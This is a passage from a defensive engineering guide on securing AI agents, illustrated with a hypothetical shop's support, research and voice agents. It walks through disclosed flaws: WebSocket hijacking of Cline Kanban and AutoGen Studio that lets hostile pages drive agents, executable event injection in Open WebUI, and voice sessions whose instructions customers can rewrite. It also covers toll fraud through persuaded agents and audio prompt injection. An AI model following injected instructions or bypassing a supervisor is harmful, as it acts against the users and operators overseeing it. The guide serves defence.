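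The usual reply is that fixed rules should decide routine tool calls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the system first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The shop's refund limits already work this way.

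Suppose that the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and 360 of them qualify for automatic payment. Hossain and colleagues' best screen took people about 33 seconds per decision:

Without the rule: 400 × 33 seconds = 3 hours 40 minutes

With the rule: 40 × 33 seconds = 22 minutes

A supervisor can plausibly give 40 requests proper attention. But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action separately. Another first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of action.

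The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The study took about 11 minutes on average, too short to test fatigue over a working day. Some participants may also have welcomed extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

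Yan's results are a reason not to rely on users to write their own rules. They are a weaker argument against the shop's threshold, because the operator sets it. The threshold also decides most cases without asking anyone, and a rule saves attention only when it gives a definite answer.

Automated review can help with the cases in between. Anthropic's check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An automated reviewer may also read text that an attacker wrote. The shop could let the reviewer refuse a suspicious refund or send a small one to a supervisor, but it shouldn't let the reviewer approve a refund that the rules reserve for a person.

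The shop also needs a plan for days when requests arrive faster than supervisors can read them, because of a faulty batch of lamps or an attacker flooding the queue. The gateway can limit how many open requests each customer may have. Requests that supervisors can't review in time should expire unpaid, and the agent should tell those customers that the shop has not yet decided.

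## Securing screens that steer several agents

A person who supervises a dozen agents needs a screen that shows what each one is doing and lets them step in. The server behind the screen collects the output of all the agents, sends it to one or more viewers and passes the viewers' commands back to the agents. Anyone with a single connection to this server may therefore be able to read the output of every agent and steer them all.

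Suppose the shop now handles 20 support conversations at once and adds a research agent that browses manufacturers' websites for recall notices. Supervisors watch all 21 sessions from one console. A stolen console connection could expose 20 customers' conversations, and a supervisor could send a command to the wrong agent. The console also displays untrusted text from customers and websites beside the buttons that control the other agents.

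### Cline Kanban's three endpoints

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its Kanban feature shows agent tasks as cards on a board in the browser, and a server on the developer's computer connects the board to the agents. Layani (2026) reported in *Hijacking the Agent* that version 0.1.59 of this server had three WebSocket endpoints, none of which required a login or checked the Origin header. The server was therefore open to cross-site WebSocket hijacking, as OpenClaw had been. Layani's company, Oasis Security, disclosed the flaw on 7 May 2026 and rated its severity 9.7 out of 10.

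| Endpoint | Purpose | What a hostile page could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace state | Sends a full snapshot on connection, then live updates | Read file paths, task descriptions, code history and chats with the agent |
| Terminal input and output | Relays raw bytes to and from the agent's terminal | Give the agent instructions as if the developer had typed them |
| Session control | Accepts commands about running tasks | Stop a task |

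A client had to name a task and a workspace to use the terminal or control endpoint. The state feed supplied both identifiers whenever an agent was active, so a page connected to the feed could wait for an agent to start work and then use them to reach it. Longer, random identifiers would not have helped, because the server sent them to anyone who connected.

Cline's default settings made the terminal endpoint more dangerous by letting the agent run shell commands and change files without asking. An injected instruction could therefore take effect with the developer's full rights. Layani recommends turning this option off, but that helps less if the agent asks for permission in the same terminal, since anyone who can type there may also be able to approve the request. Approvals should reach the server over a separate connection from the agent's input.

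Layani lists Chrome among the browsers where the attack worked, so the test probably used a version without the permission prompt that Chrome added in April.

Cline fixed the flaw in version 0.1.66 of the `kanban` package, according to *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026). However, OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026) files the flaw under the `cline` package, in versions up to 2.13.0, and rates it 9.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), published on 1 June, says that no patch was publicly available. The mix-up probably arose because the `cline` program starts the `kanban` server. Administrators should check which version of `kanban` is running, because a scanner that follows these records could pass a newer `cline` that still starts an old server.

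The fix may also be narrower than OSV's advisory, which recommended an origin check, a random session token and authentication on the terminal connections. VPNCentral's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* reports that Cline's changelog mentions origin and host checks. If version 0.1.66 added nothing else, websites can no longer connect, but another program on the computer can still forge both headers.

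CraftedSignal, a feed of security advisories, lists a similar flaw in a second Cline product, the Hub dashboard. The dashboard didn't check origins, and it skipped its authorization check when no secret was configured. If the secret is optional, anyone who accepts the defaults is unprotected, so the server shouldn't start without one.

### AutoJack in AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for building multi-agent systems. Developers use it to assemble agents, connect MCP tools and compare sessions side by side. In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on it called AutoJack, which begins when a browsing agent on the same computer opens a hostile page. A script on the page connects to AutoGen Studio over a WebSocket and makes it start a program of the attacker's choice under the developer's account. Microsoft presented AutoJack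 as research and, according to The Hacker News (2026), reported no real attacks.

Microsoft identified three weaknesses. The first was that the server trusted connections from localhost, which, according to Microsoft, included connections from a page in the agent's browser.

The second was a gap in authentication. AutoGen Studio's central login check skipped the MCP routes because the developers expected the WebSocket handler to do its own check, which it never did. Turning on login therefore protected the rest of the application but not this route. The MCP Python SDK had a comparable gap before version 1.28.1. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59950* explains that the SDK could check the Host and Origin headers on its HTTP transports, but its WebSocket transport didn't use those checks. A single admission routine for every endpoint, HTTP or WebSocket, would close both gaps.

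The third weakness was that AutoGen Studio let the client supply the command for starting an MCP server in the WebSocket address, and ran that command without checking it against a list of approved programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37006* (2026) records a similar flaw in gpt-researcher, a research agent. In versions up to 0.14.7, an unauthenticated attacker could run code by sending a malicious MCP configuration to the agent's WebSocket endpoint.

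AutoGen's commit log dates the fix to 11 March 2026, three months before the disclosure. The client now sends the launch parameters in an ordinary HTTP request, and the server stores them under a random ID. When the client opens the WebSocket with that ID, the server retrieves the parameters and deletes the entry, so the ID works only once. The server rejects unknown IDs, and the MCP routes now go through the normal login check.

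Moving the parameters into an HTTP request brings back some of the browser's protection. If the server returns the ID in its reply, the same-origin policy normally keeps a hostile page from reading it. But anyone allowed to send the HTTP request can still choose which program runs, and with login turned off, any program on the computer could send it. Microsoft advises developers to allow only approved executables, but doesn't list this among the changes to AutoGen Studio. In a stricter design, the client sends only the name of a tool server, and the command stays in a settings file that only administrators can edit.

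### Whether the agent defeated the origin check

Microsoft says that AutoGen Studio accepted only localhost origins, and that a page in the agent's browser passed this check because the browser ran on the same computer. But the Origin header normally identifies the site a page came from, such as `attacker.example`, regardless of which computer the browser runs on or whether a person or an agent controls it. Microsoft also writes that the script's origin is whatever site the agent navigated to, which would pass the check only if the hostile page also came from localhost.

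A server that checks only the network address will accept the agent's browser, because every browser on the computer reaches AutoGen Studio from a loopback address. It will also accept the developer's own browser, which Microsoft says the origin check would have blocked.

A simpler explanation may be that the WebSocket handler never checked the Origin header. In Microsoft's excerpt of the code, the handler reads the launch parameters and starts the session without checking that header, and Microsoft classifies the weakness as missing origin validation. The list of permitted origins may have belonged to the application's CORS settings, which tell browsers which sites may read its HTTP responses but don't restrict WebSocket connections. *ADK Origin Check Middleware*, the documentation for another agent server, describes the origin check and the CORS settings as separate components.

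According to the same documentation, the Origin header includes the port, and the check requires an exact match. AutoGen Studio runs on port 8081 by default, so its page would send `http://localhost:8081`, but Microsoft's list contains `http://localhost` and `http://127.0.0.1`, without a port. An exact check against that list would have locked out AutoGen Studio's interface, so the server either matched more loosely or didn't apply the list to this route.

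Microsoft's demonstration doesn't settle the matter. The write-up places the hostile page at `attacker.example` but also calls it a controlled local proof of concept. If the test page came from localhost, it would have passed even a working origin check.

If the handler had no origin check, a developer who opened the hostile page in their own browser was also exposed, and a correct check would have stopped the attack from any ordinary website, so teams should keep their origin checks. Microsoft's warning still applies to agents that can run code, because their programs can forge the Origin header. Only isolation, or a credential the agent can't obtain, will keep those programs out.

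### Which versions were affected

Microsoft says the vulnerable route never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index most Python users install packages from. It inspected the stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP route. The Hacker News downloaded the development builds 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2 from PyPI and found the vulnerable handler in both. The *autogenstudio* page on pepy.tech, a download counter, also lists 0.4.3.dev2, dated 23 July 2025.

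The two accounts are consistent if "release" means a stable release. But Microsoft also writes that the code never shipped in a published package, and the development builds contradict that. In its post, Microsoft prints login code that names the MCP routes and attributes it to "the version on PyPI", yet it found no mention of those routes when it searched version 0.4.2.2. The login code could have come from one of the development builds.

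| Installation | Vulnerable route | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4.2.2 from PyPI | Absent | Nothing for this flaw |
| 0.4.3.dev1 or 0.4.3.dev2 from PyPI | Present | Build from fixed source, or return to 0.4.2.2 and do without MCP in the interface |
| Source code with the MCP feature, before commit b047730 | Present | Update the source |
| Source code from commit b047730 onward | Hardened | Turn on login |

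Few people probably installed the development builds, because Python's installer ignores them unless the user requests one. Neither build appears in pepy.tech's ranking of versions by downloads over a recent quarter, where the lowest entry has about 1,700 downloads. In June, PyPI still offered both builds and had no version with the fix. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, with no new features planned, so affected users shouldn't wait for a new package.

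### Events that ran as code in Open WebUI

A server can also attack a screen that connects to it, even over a one-way stream that may seem safer than a WebSocket. Open WebUI is a self-hosted web interface for language models. Its Direct Connections feature links it to an external model server, which returns its output as a one-way stream of server-sent events.

TechRadar's *This WebUI vulnerability allows remote code execution* describes CVE-2025-64496, which Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato disclosed in October 2025. In Open WebUI versions up to 0.6.34, a model server could send an "execute" event containing JavaScript, which the user's page would run. The script could steal the user's login token and take over the account. Combined with the Functions API, the flaw could also let an attacker run code on the server hosting the interface.

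The flaw has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Direct Connections is off by default. A victim had to turn it on and add the hostile server's address, although an attacker could persuade someone to do both. Version 0.6.35 blocks "execute" events from directly connected servers.

The protection has to be in the page that receives the events. An origin check on Open WebUI's server wouldn't have helped, because the user had chosen to connect to the hostile model server. *WebSocket Security* advises clients to treat every server message as data, and the same rule applies to server-sent events.

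For the shop's console, this means a fixed list of event types, none of which contains code. The page inserts an agent's words as plain text, so any HTML in them appears as characters. If a developer makes a mistake, a content security policy, a header that tells the browser which scripts a page may run, can still block an injected script. Terminal output also needs cleaning, because control sequences in it can move the cursor and overwrite earlier lines. If the console has to preview a web page an agent produced, it should use a sandboxed frame that can't reach the rest of the console. Otherwise a script in one agent's output could use the supervisor's rights over all 21 sessions.

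### Separate rights to read, steer and administer

Cline Kanban had separate endpoints for reading, typing and stopping, but this gave no protection because none of them required a permission. The shop should therefore separate the permissions as well as the connections.

| Channel | What it carries | Who may use it | What the gateway requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Status of all sessions; transcripts of assigned ones | Supervisors | Console login |
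| Steer | Messages to an agent; refund decisions; ending a session | The supervisor assigned to that session | Console login and a permit for that session |
| Administer | Instructions, tools, launch commands and limits | A few named staff | A separate service with its own login |

The gateway issues a steering permit when a supervisor opens a session they are assigned to. It ties the permit to the supervisor, the console connection and that session, and cancels it after a few minutes without use. The read channel includes session IDs but never includes permits, so someone who obtains a copy of the feed learns which sessions exist but can't control them.

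Commands on the steering channel should be structured events, such as "send this message to session 552", so the gateway can check whether each command is allowed. It can't do this with a raw terminal connection, which carries only bytes. If staff need a terminal to repair an agent, the shop should treat that as administrative access.

It is harder to decide who should be able to stop an agent. If an agent starts sending customers wrong information, any supervisor who notices should be able to halt it without first getting a permit. But a broad right to stop agents lets an attacker with one stolen login shut down support. The shop can let every supervisor pause any session but require a steering permit to end one. During a pause, the gateway keeps the conversation and starts no new tool calls, so a mistaken or malicious pause only makes the customer wait briefly until someone undoes it. A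 tool call that has already started should finish, since interrupting a refund halfway could leave the records wrong.

### Sending state to many viewers

The gateway has to filter data separately for each viewer before sending it. The simplest way to keep several screens current is to send everything to all of them and let each page hide what its user doesn't need, but the hidden data still reaches the browser.

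The shop's list of sessions needs only a case number, a status and a waiting time. The gateway sends a transcript when an assigned supervisor opens the case and stops when they close it. Suppose that eight supervisors are on duty, that each agent produces 2 kilobytes of events a second, and that a status line takes 100 bytes a second:

Everything to everyone: 21 × 2 × 8 = 336 kilobytes a second

Status lines plus one open transcript each: (21 × 0.1 × 8) + (2 × 8) ≈ 33 kilobytes a second

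A modern network can easily carry either amount. The security benefit is larger, because an eavesdropper on one supervisor's connection receives one transcript at a time instead of 21.

A viewer who connects late needs a snapshot of the current state, then the updates. Both must pass through the same filter, or a field removed from the snapshot could reappear in the first update. The gateway should also number its updates and include the latest number in the snapshot. If a console receives update 108 after update 105, it detects the gap and requests a new snapshot. Without the numbers, it might keep showing a session as running after another supervisor has paused it.

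One slow console shouldn't delay the others, so each needs its own queue. When a queue grows too long, the gateway can discard old status lines, because only the newest matters. It can't discard transcripts or refund requests, so if those back up, it should mark the screen as out of date, disable the buttons and send a fresh snapshot.

Access also changes while screens are open. If the shop moves a case to another supervisor, the gateway must end the first supervisor's subscription and cancel their permit in the same step. The gateway can't take back text that the first supervisor's browser has already received, which is another reason to send so little in advance.

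### Labelling each message with its agent

A supervisor needs to know which agent wrote each message on a shared screen, and the text alone can't establish this. A web page could lead a research agent to write "Support agent 7: the customer has passed the identity check". If the console shows all output in one stream, that message may look like it came from support agent 7.

The gateway should attach the label itself, based on the connection that delivered the message. In a code example from AutoGen, the program fills in each message's `source` field when it creates the message. Such a field is only as reliable as the program that sets it, so the gateway should overwrite any label an agent supplies. The console should display the label outside the area where agent text can appear. Colour alone is a weak label because an agent's output may be able to imitate it.

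A useful label includes the agent, the session, a sequence number and the kind of content, such as the agent's own words or a tool result. The label should also stay with text that moves between agents. If the research agent's summary of a recall notice reaches a support agent, the gateway should record that the summary came from the web. The record may not affect the model's behavior, but the gateway can use it, for example to send any refund that relies on the summary to a supervisor.

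Each command also needs a label naming the session that was on screen when the supervisor began typing, and the gateway should reject the command if that session has ended. Suppose a supervisor is typing to the agent in session 552 when the list reorders and a different session becomes selected. If the console sends the message to the selected session, the wrong customer's agent receives it.

The gateway should log the sender, connection and origin of each command. Cline Kanban didn't record the origin of its connections, and Layani notes that injected input looked the same as the developer's own when reviewed later.

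Monitoring the computer for suspicious programs can only partly replace these records. Layani argues that endpoint security tools can't distinguish a command the developer requested from an injected one, because the agent starts both. Microsoft says Defender can catch attacks like AutoJack, in which a Python or Node process starts an unexpected program. Microsoft and Layani's company both sell security products, but their claims concern different situations. An alert is meaningful when a prototyping server starts a command shell, because it rarely has a reason to, but less so when a coding agent does, because it starts shells all day.

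### Keeping browsing agents away from control servers

The research agent opens pages that strangers wrote, so the shop should assume some will be hostile. Filters may catch an instruction that steers the agent to a bad page, but they don't stop a script once the page has loaded. Microsoft says this of its own filter, Prompt Shields. So the browser needs to run where it can't reach anything that controls other agents.

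Microsoft suggests running the browsing agent under a different user account, in a container (a packaged environment that shares the computer's operating system) or in a virtual machine. These options don't give the same protection. A separate account can stop the agent from reading the developer's files, but programs on all accounts normally share one localhost.

| Where the browsing agent runs | Can it reach control servers on the host's localhost? | Can it read the developer's token files? |
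|---|---|---|
| Same account | Yes | Usually |
| Different account | Yes | No, if file permissions are correct |
| Container that shares the host's network | Yes | Only if someone has shared the folder |
| Container or virtual machine with its own network | No, unless the software provides a route to the host | Only if someone has shared the folder |
| Separate machine | No | No |

Running the agent under a different account can be enough if every local control server requires a token from a file that the agent can't read. It doesn't protect a server such as Cline Kanban 0.1.59, which required no token. A separate network protects even badly written servers, so it is the better default. Microsoft also advises AutoGen Studio's users to accept connections only from localhost and to block all others with a firewall. That keeps other machines out but doesn't stop AutoJack, whose connection never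 leaves the computer.

The browsing agent's outgoing traffic also needs rules, which the shop can enforce by routing the agent's web requests through a proxy that refuses loopback and private addresses. The proxy should check the address it actually connects to, since a public domain name can point to a private address. The permission prompts that browsers now show for local connections are a poor substitute because nobody may be watching the agent's browser, so the shop should set that browser to refuse those connections automatically.

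The software that controls the agent's browser can also be a target. GitLab's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server vulnerable to DNS Rebinding Attack* reports that versions of Playwright MCP, a Microsoft server that lets agents operate a browser, before 0.0.40 didn't validate the Origin header, so a web page could use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools. The server has to run close to the browser, so network isolation may not separate them. Where possible, the agent should start the server as a child process and communicate with it through standard input and output, which leaves no network port for a page to connect to.

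In the shop, the research agent runs on its own virtual machine without a supervisor's login or access to the refund tool. It sends its findings to the gateway as structured records, each with a product number, a recall date and the address of the source page. The gateway accepts nothing else from that machine. A hostile page could still plant a false recall, so a supervisor checks the source before the support agents use the record.

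## Placing credentials and tools in a voice agent

The shop's research agent runs on a machine that the shop controls. A customer's voice session starts in a browser that the customer controls, so the shop has to decide which credentials, settings and tools to keep out of that browser. Much depends on the route the audio takes to the model provider. Four layouts are common:

- **Direct with a token:** The browser connects straight to the provider with an ephemeral token, a short-lived credential that lets a client open a session without holding the long-lived API key.
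- **Relay:** The browser connects to the gateway, which passes everything on over its own connection to the provider. The shop has used this layout so far.
- **Direct with a sideband:** The browser exchanges audio with the provider, and the gateway opens a sideband connection, which is a second connection to the same session.
- **Telephone bridge:** A phone company sends the sound of a call to a media bridge, a program on the shop's server that relays it to the provider.

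| Layout | Who receives the audio | Who holds the API key | Who can change instructions and tools | Where the shop's tools run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct with a token | Provider | Gateway | Customer, unless the token locks the settings | Browser, unless the page forwards tool calls to the gateway |
| Relay | Gateway and provider | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway |
| Direct with a sideband | Provider; with GPT-Live, the gateway gets a copy | Gateway | Gateway; also the customer, unless the provider restricts the browser | Gateway |
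| Telephone bridge | Phone company, bridge and provider | Bridge | Bridge | Gateway |

The API key stays on the shop's servers in all four layouts. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI WebRTC Audio demo*, explained that before December 2024 a browser could connect to OpenAI's Realtime API only with the API key itself, which any user could then read. Developers had to build a relay to hide the key until ephemeral tokens became available.

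### How the browser gets a token

Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes a process that works much the same way at OpenAI and xAI. In the shop, it would run as follows:

1. The customer logs in and clicks the microphone button. The browser requests a token from the gateway and sends the login cookie.
2. The gateway checks the origin, the login and the customer's usage limits.
3. The gateway uses its API key to request a token from the provider. It specifies how long the token should last and, if the provider allows it, the agent's settings.
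4. The provider returns the token, and the gateway passes it to the browser.
5. The browser opens a session with the provider and presents the token in place of an API key.
6. Audio then travels between the browser and the provider without passing through the gateway.

Step 2 is the easiest to leave out. Google warns that the tokens are only as secure as the operator's authentication. The sample endpoint that issues Realtime tokens in OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* has no login check. If the shop deployed that sample unchanged, strangers could get tokens and talk to the model at the shop's expense.

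OpenAI also offers a way to connect without giving the browser a token. The browser sends the gateway a description of its proposed audio connection, and the gateway forwards this to OpenAI with the API key and the agent's settings. OpenAI's reply contains the details the browser needs to connect. GPT-Live uses this method, and the Realtime API offers it as the "unified interface". According to OpenAI, this method is simpler to set up and connects faster than using a token, but no session can start if the gateway is down.

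### How long a token lasts

A token's lifetime may limit only the opening of a session, not its length. OpenAI's *Create client secret* says that a session can continue after its token has expired. Suppose a customer receives a token with the default lifetime of ten minutes and opens a session at the last moment. A Realtime session can last an hour:

10 minutes + 60 minutes = 70 minutes

The customer could therefore still be talking an hour after the token expired. If the shop closes the customer's account in the meantime, the gateway has to end the session itself.

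By default, Google gives the browser one minute to open a session and 30 minutes to send messages. xAI's *Ephemeral Tokens* uses a five-minute token lifetime in its examples.

| | OpenAI Realtime | Google Gemini Live | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open a session | 10 minutes by default; 10 seconds to 2 hours | 1 minute by default | 5 minutes in the examples |
| Sessions per token | Several, until the token expires | One by default | No limit documented |
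| Does the token limit the session's length? | No | Yes, to 30 minutes by default | No limit documented |
| Agent's settings | Operator can attach them, but the client can override them | Operator can lock all or some of them | Operator cannot attach them |

At Google, "one use" of a token means one session, which may need several connections, and Google accepts the same token for each. Firebase's *Manage sessions for the Live API* says each connection lasts about ten minutes, so the browser has to reconnect at least twice to use the full half hour.

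Reuse makes a stolen OpenAI token more expensive. Suppose a thief uses one to open 100 half-hour conversations like the one in the earlier cost estimate:

100 × $2.50 = $250, if OpenAI can cache all the repeated input

100 × $40 = $4,000, with no caching

Limits on the shop's OpenAI account might stop the thief sooner. A shorter token lifetime also helps, because the browser needs the token only for the few seconds it takes to connect. *Realtime Agent*, from the voice company Smallest.ai, describes a token that works once and expires after 30 seconds. The shop can set the same lifetime at OpenAI and have the browser request a new token if a slow phone network delays the connection past 30 seconds. It can't make an OpenAI token single-use, so a quick thief could still open several sessions before the token expires.

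### What a customer can do with a valid token

A token hides the API key from the customer but gives them control of the session. They can connect with their own program instead of the shop's page and use the model for something unrelated. With an OpenAI token, they can also replace the instructions and tools that the gateway attached. With an xAI token, the client must supply the settings after connecting, so the customer can read them in the page and change them.

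Developers noticed these problems early on. In *WebRTC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer noted that users could watch a session's events in their own browser even if the server had set the prompt. In another thread, *RealtimeAPI*, a developer worried that a client could change the settings without the server detecting it, and another replied that only a relay would prevent this.

Google's locked settings solve part of this by letting the gateway lock the agent's instructions when it requests the token and keep them on the server. But the browser still answers the model's tool calls, so a customer can forge the result of a parcel lookup.

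Refunds must therefore run on the gateway under the customer's own rights, and the payment key must never leave the server. When the model requests a refund, the page forwards the request to the gateway. A customer can send the same request without the model, so the gateway should treat it like a form the customer filled in. It takes the customer's identity from the login and applies the shop's usual ownership checks, refund totals and approval threshold.

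These checks can't establish whether the lamp was broken. With a relay, the model assesses that claim under the shop's instructions, so the customer has to persuade it. If the customer has a token that lets them rewrite the instructions, they can collect automatic refunds up to their limit without persuading it. The shop could send every refund to a supervisor, but that would require the hours of daily review that the $50 threshold avoids. It could also have a second model assess each claim on the gateway, where the customer can't edit the instructions. If it does neither, it should assume that the agent's judgement provides no protection and set the automatic limits accordingly.

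### Adding a sideband connection

A sideband connection lets the gateway access a session whose audio goes directly between the browser and the provider. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains how the gateway can follow the transcript, change some settings and return tool results. The gateway can then receive a refund call from the model without relying on the browser to forward it.

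The gateway needs a Realtime session's ID before it can attach to the session. If the browser opens the session with a token, OpenAI sends the ID to the browser. A dishonest customer can withhold the ID, and then the gateway can't watch the session or hang up. With the unified interface, the gateway sets up the session and receives the ID directly, so the shop should use it for Realtime sessions that need a sideband.

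Attaching also requires the API key, so a stranger who learns an ID can't attach with that alone. Inworld's *Realtime API* works the same way. But the gateway holds the key, so if it attached to any ID that a browser supplied, a customer could use it to reach someone else's session (a confused deputy problem). The gateway should store each ID in the customer's record when it creates the session and look it up there.

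OpenAI notes that even with the sideband, the browser can still receive session events. Over a WebRTC connection, it can also send commands. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, nobody can replace the voice model's original instructions once a session has started, but a command can add new ones. Another command can change the background model's instructions and tools if OpenAI manages that model. The shop should use OpenAI's client permissions for WebRTC connections to deny the browser any commands its page doesn't need, then confirm that OpenAI rejects those commands.

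Both connections may receive the same tool call, so OpenAI advises developers to assign each action to either the browser or the server. Refunds have to be assigned to the gateway. A customer's browser might still try to answer the call first with a false result. OpenAI rejects duplicate results in GPT-Live sessions, so the gateway's real result could then be rejected, and the agent might tell the customer that the shop had paid a refund when it had not. A false parcel status could do more damage if the shop relied on it to decide a refund, so the gateway should decide refunds from its own records and not from the conversation.

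Some of what the gateway sends may reach the customer. OpenAI provides a command for adding background information that the model doesn't immediately say aloud, but warns that it doesn't guarantee secrecy. The gateway shouldn't use it for passwords or for a supervisor's private notes about suspected fraud.

GPT-Live's sideband also sends the gateway copies of the audio, including sound that arrives while the session's input is muted. If a customer clicks "mute" and the page only tells OpenAI to mute the input, the browser keeps transmitting and the gateway keeps receiving copies, even though the customer may think nobody can hear them. To prevent this, the page should stop the microphone itself.

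### Connecting a telephone

A phone call can reach the model through the shop's media bridge or go directly to the provider. OpenAI's *Choose a telephony connection* describes both options. The direct option uses SIP, the protocol that sets up phone calls over the internet. The phone company exchanges encrypted audio with OpenAI, while the shop's server decides whether to accept the call and runs the tools. A bridge lets the shop process the audio itself, but the shop then has to manage interruptions and secure two connections.

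#### Signed webhooks and the media stream

Before any audio flows, the phone company usually tells the shop about the call with a webhook, an HTTP request that reports an event. Anyone who finds the webhook's address can send a false request, so the shop needs to check each request's signature. SignalWire computes this signature as an HMAC over the request's address and body, using a key it shares with the shop. The shop's server repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the values differ.

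Without a signing key, SignalWire's software logs a warning and accepts unsigned requests, so the shop's server should refuse to start if the key is missing. The signature covers the exact public address, so a server behind a reverse proxy must be configured with that address or it will reject genuine requests.

OpenAI signs the webhook it sends when a SIP call arrives and tells developers to discard repeated deliveries, which could start the same work twice. During a migration from the Realtime API to GPT-Live, one call may also trigger a webhook from each, so only one program should decide whether to accept the call.

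With a bridge, the phone company also opens a WebSocket to carry the call's audio. The webhook's signature doesn't cover this connection. A stranger who knew the bridge's address could connect, pretend to be the phone company and supply any caller number. An origin check won't help, because the phone company's server isn't a browser.

The shop can link the two connections by answering the signed webhook with a stream address that contains a random token. The token works once, expires after 30 seconds and is tied to one call. The bridge checks it before opening a paid session with the model provider. If the phone company also signs the WebSocket handshake, the bridge should verify that signature too.

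Tool calls may need a similar link to the current voice call. SignalWire's software can issue a token for each sensitive function and tie it to that voice call. The signature shows that SignalWire sent the request, while the token shows which voice call the request belongs to. These tokens expire after an hour by default, so a caller who stays on the line longer loses access to the protected functions. Operators can extend the lifetime to cover their longest calls.

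#### Caller ID and identity

The calling side supplies caller ID. In OpenAI's interface for outgoing calls, for example, the application fills in the caller number it wants to send to its phone company. Some phone companies may refuse a number their customer doesn't own, but the shop can't rely on every company to do so. OpenAI describes the headers of an incoming SIP call as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization".

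Even a genuine phone number identifies only the line, not the person calling. A relative may be using the phone, and a familiar voice is poor evidence because software can clone voices. The shop can use the number to guess which customer is calling, as long as the agent reveals nothing about that customer before confirming the caller's identity.

The caller then has to pass the code check from the threat model by entering the code on the keypad. On direct SIP calls, OpenAI reports each key press to the sideband as a separate event, so the gateway can check the code itself. If it is correct, the gateway attaches the customer's identity to the call, and the refund tool treats the caller like a customer who has logged in on the website.

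#### Toll fraud

Toll fraud often involves numbers that charge a high rate and share the income with the fraudster. An agent that can place or transfer calls creates a new way to do this. Suppose an attacker persuades the agent to call a number that costs $2 a minute. OpenAI limits a connected outgoing call to two hours:

120 minutes × $2 = $240 for one call

50 calls × $240 = $12,000

The model should therefore never choose a phone number. A transfer tool can accept a department name, such as "returns", and the gateway can look up the number in a fixed list. For a callback, the gateway should use the number in the customer's record and check that it belongs to a country where the shop does business. The gateway should also hang up long before the two-hour limit.

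SignalWire recommends guarding against toll fraud with authentication, call limits, and monitoring for unusual call volumes and after-hours activity. The shop should also set a spending limit with its phone company, because a thief with the shop's SIP password could place calls without going through the agent, and the gateway's limits wouldn't apply.

Retries can also run up charges without any fraud. Each request to OpenAI for an outgoing call places a new call, even if the earlier request only appeared to fail. The gateway should check whether a call is already in progress before retrying.

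### Choosing a layout

Google says that a direct connection reduces latency because the audio doesn't have to pass through the operator's server. The size of the gain depends on where that server is. Suppose audio takes 40 milliseconds to travel from the browser to the provider. If it takes 25 milliseconds to reach a nearby gateway and another 25 to reach the provider, the relay adds little:

Nearby gateway: 2 × (25 + 25 − 40) = 20 milliseconds per round trip

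Distant gateway: 2 × (100 + 100 − 40) = 320 milliseconds per round trip

In its simpler speech detection mode, the Realtime API by default waits for 500 milliseconds of silence before it treats a customer's turn as finished. Few people would notice an extra 20 milliseconds of delay, but an extra 320 could make the agent seem slow, so a shop with customers on several continents would need a gateway near each group.

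Relaying audio adds little to the bill for a voice agent. An hour of continuous speech in both directions takes up about 460 megabytes, which costs about 5 cents to send on at an assumed price of $0.10 per gigabyte. GPT-Live charges $3 for an hour of voice. The staff time needed to build and maintain the relay costs more than the bandwidth.

Recordings may also affect the choice. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, notes that its traces don't show the audio path of a direct WebRTC session. The operator then has less sensitive data to protect but also less evidence if a customer disputes what the agent said. With GPT-Live, the operator can have OpenAI store a session, then download the recording within 30 days.

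| Layout | Main remaining risk | Latency | Cost beyond the model | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct with a token | Customer rewrites the session or uses it for other purposes | Lowest | Small: a service that issues tokens | Product advice without private data |
| Direct with a sideband | Customer interferes with the conversation, but not with tools on the gateway | Lowest for audio | Moderate: a second connection for each session | Order lookups; refunds that don't rely on the agent's judgement |
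| Relay | A fault or break-in at the gateway affects every conversation | Small increase if the gateway is nearby | Higher: servers and audio software | Refunds that rely on the agent's judgement |
| Telephone bridge | Callers with a false identity; toll fraud | Phone network plus a relay | Highest: phone charges as well as a relay | Customers who phone, with an identity check before any private data |

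The shop should keep the relay for its support agent, because automatic refunds depend partly on the model's assessment of a claim. If audio over the browser's WebSocket breaks up on poor networks, the shop can move to a direct connection with a sideband. The gateway would then have to create each session, restrict the browser's commands and assess refund claims separately from the conversation.

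## Handling speech that does not come from the user

A login identifies the connection but not who is speaking, whichever route the audio takes. A customer's microphone may also pick up a guest, a television or a stranger at the next table. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every typed message is addressed to the agent that receives it, whereas most sound that reaches a microphone is not.

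An audio event contains encoded sound and no record of who made it. The model therefore receives all the voices in the room as one stream and may act on any of them with the customer's rights. If it follows an instruction from an untrusted voice or sound, that is an audio prompt injection. At the shop, misleading speech could come from four sources:

- A bystander or loudspeaker: a guest says "refund the lamp too" while the customer is talking to the agent.
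- Hidden sound: a video playing in the room contains a command that people can't hear or make out.
- A cloned voice: a caller plays a synthetic imitation of the customer.
- A persuasive caller: the real customer lies about a broken lamp.

### Bystanders and shared rooms

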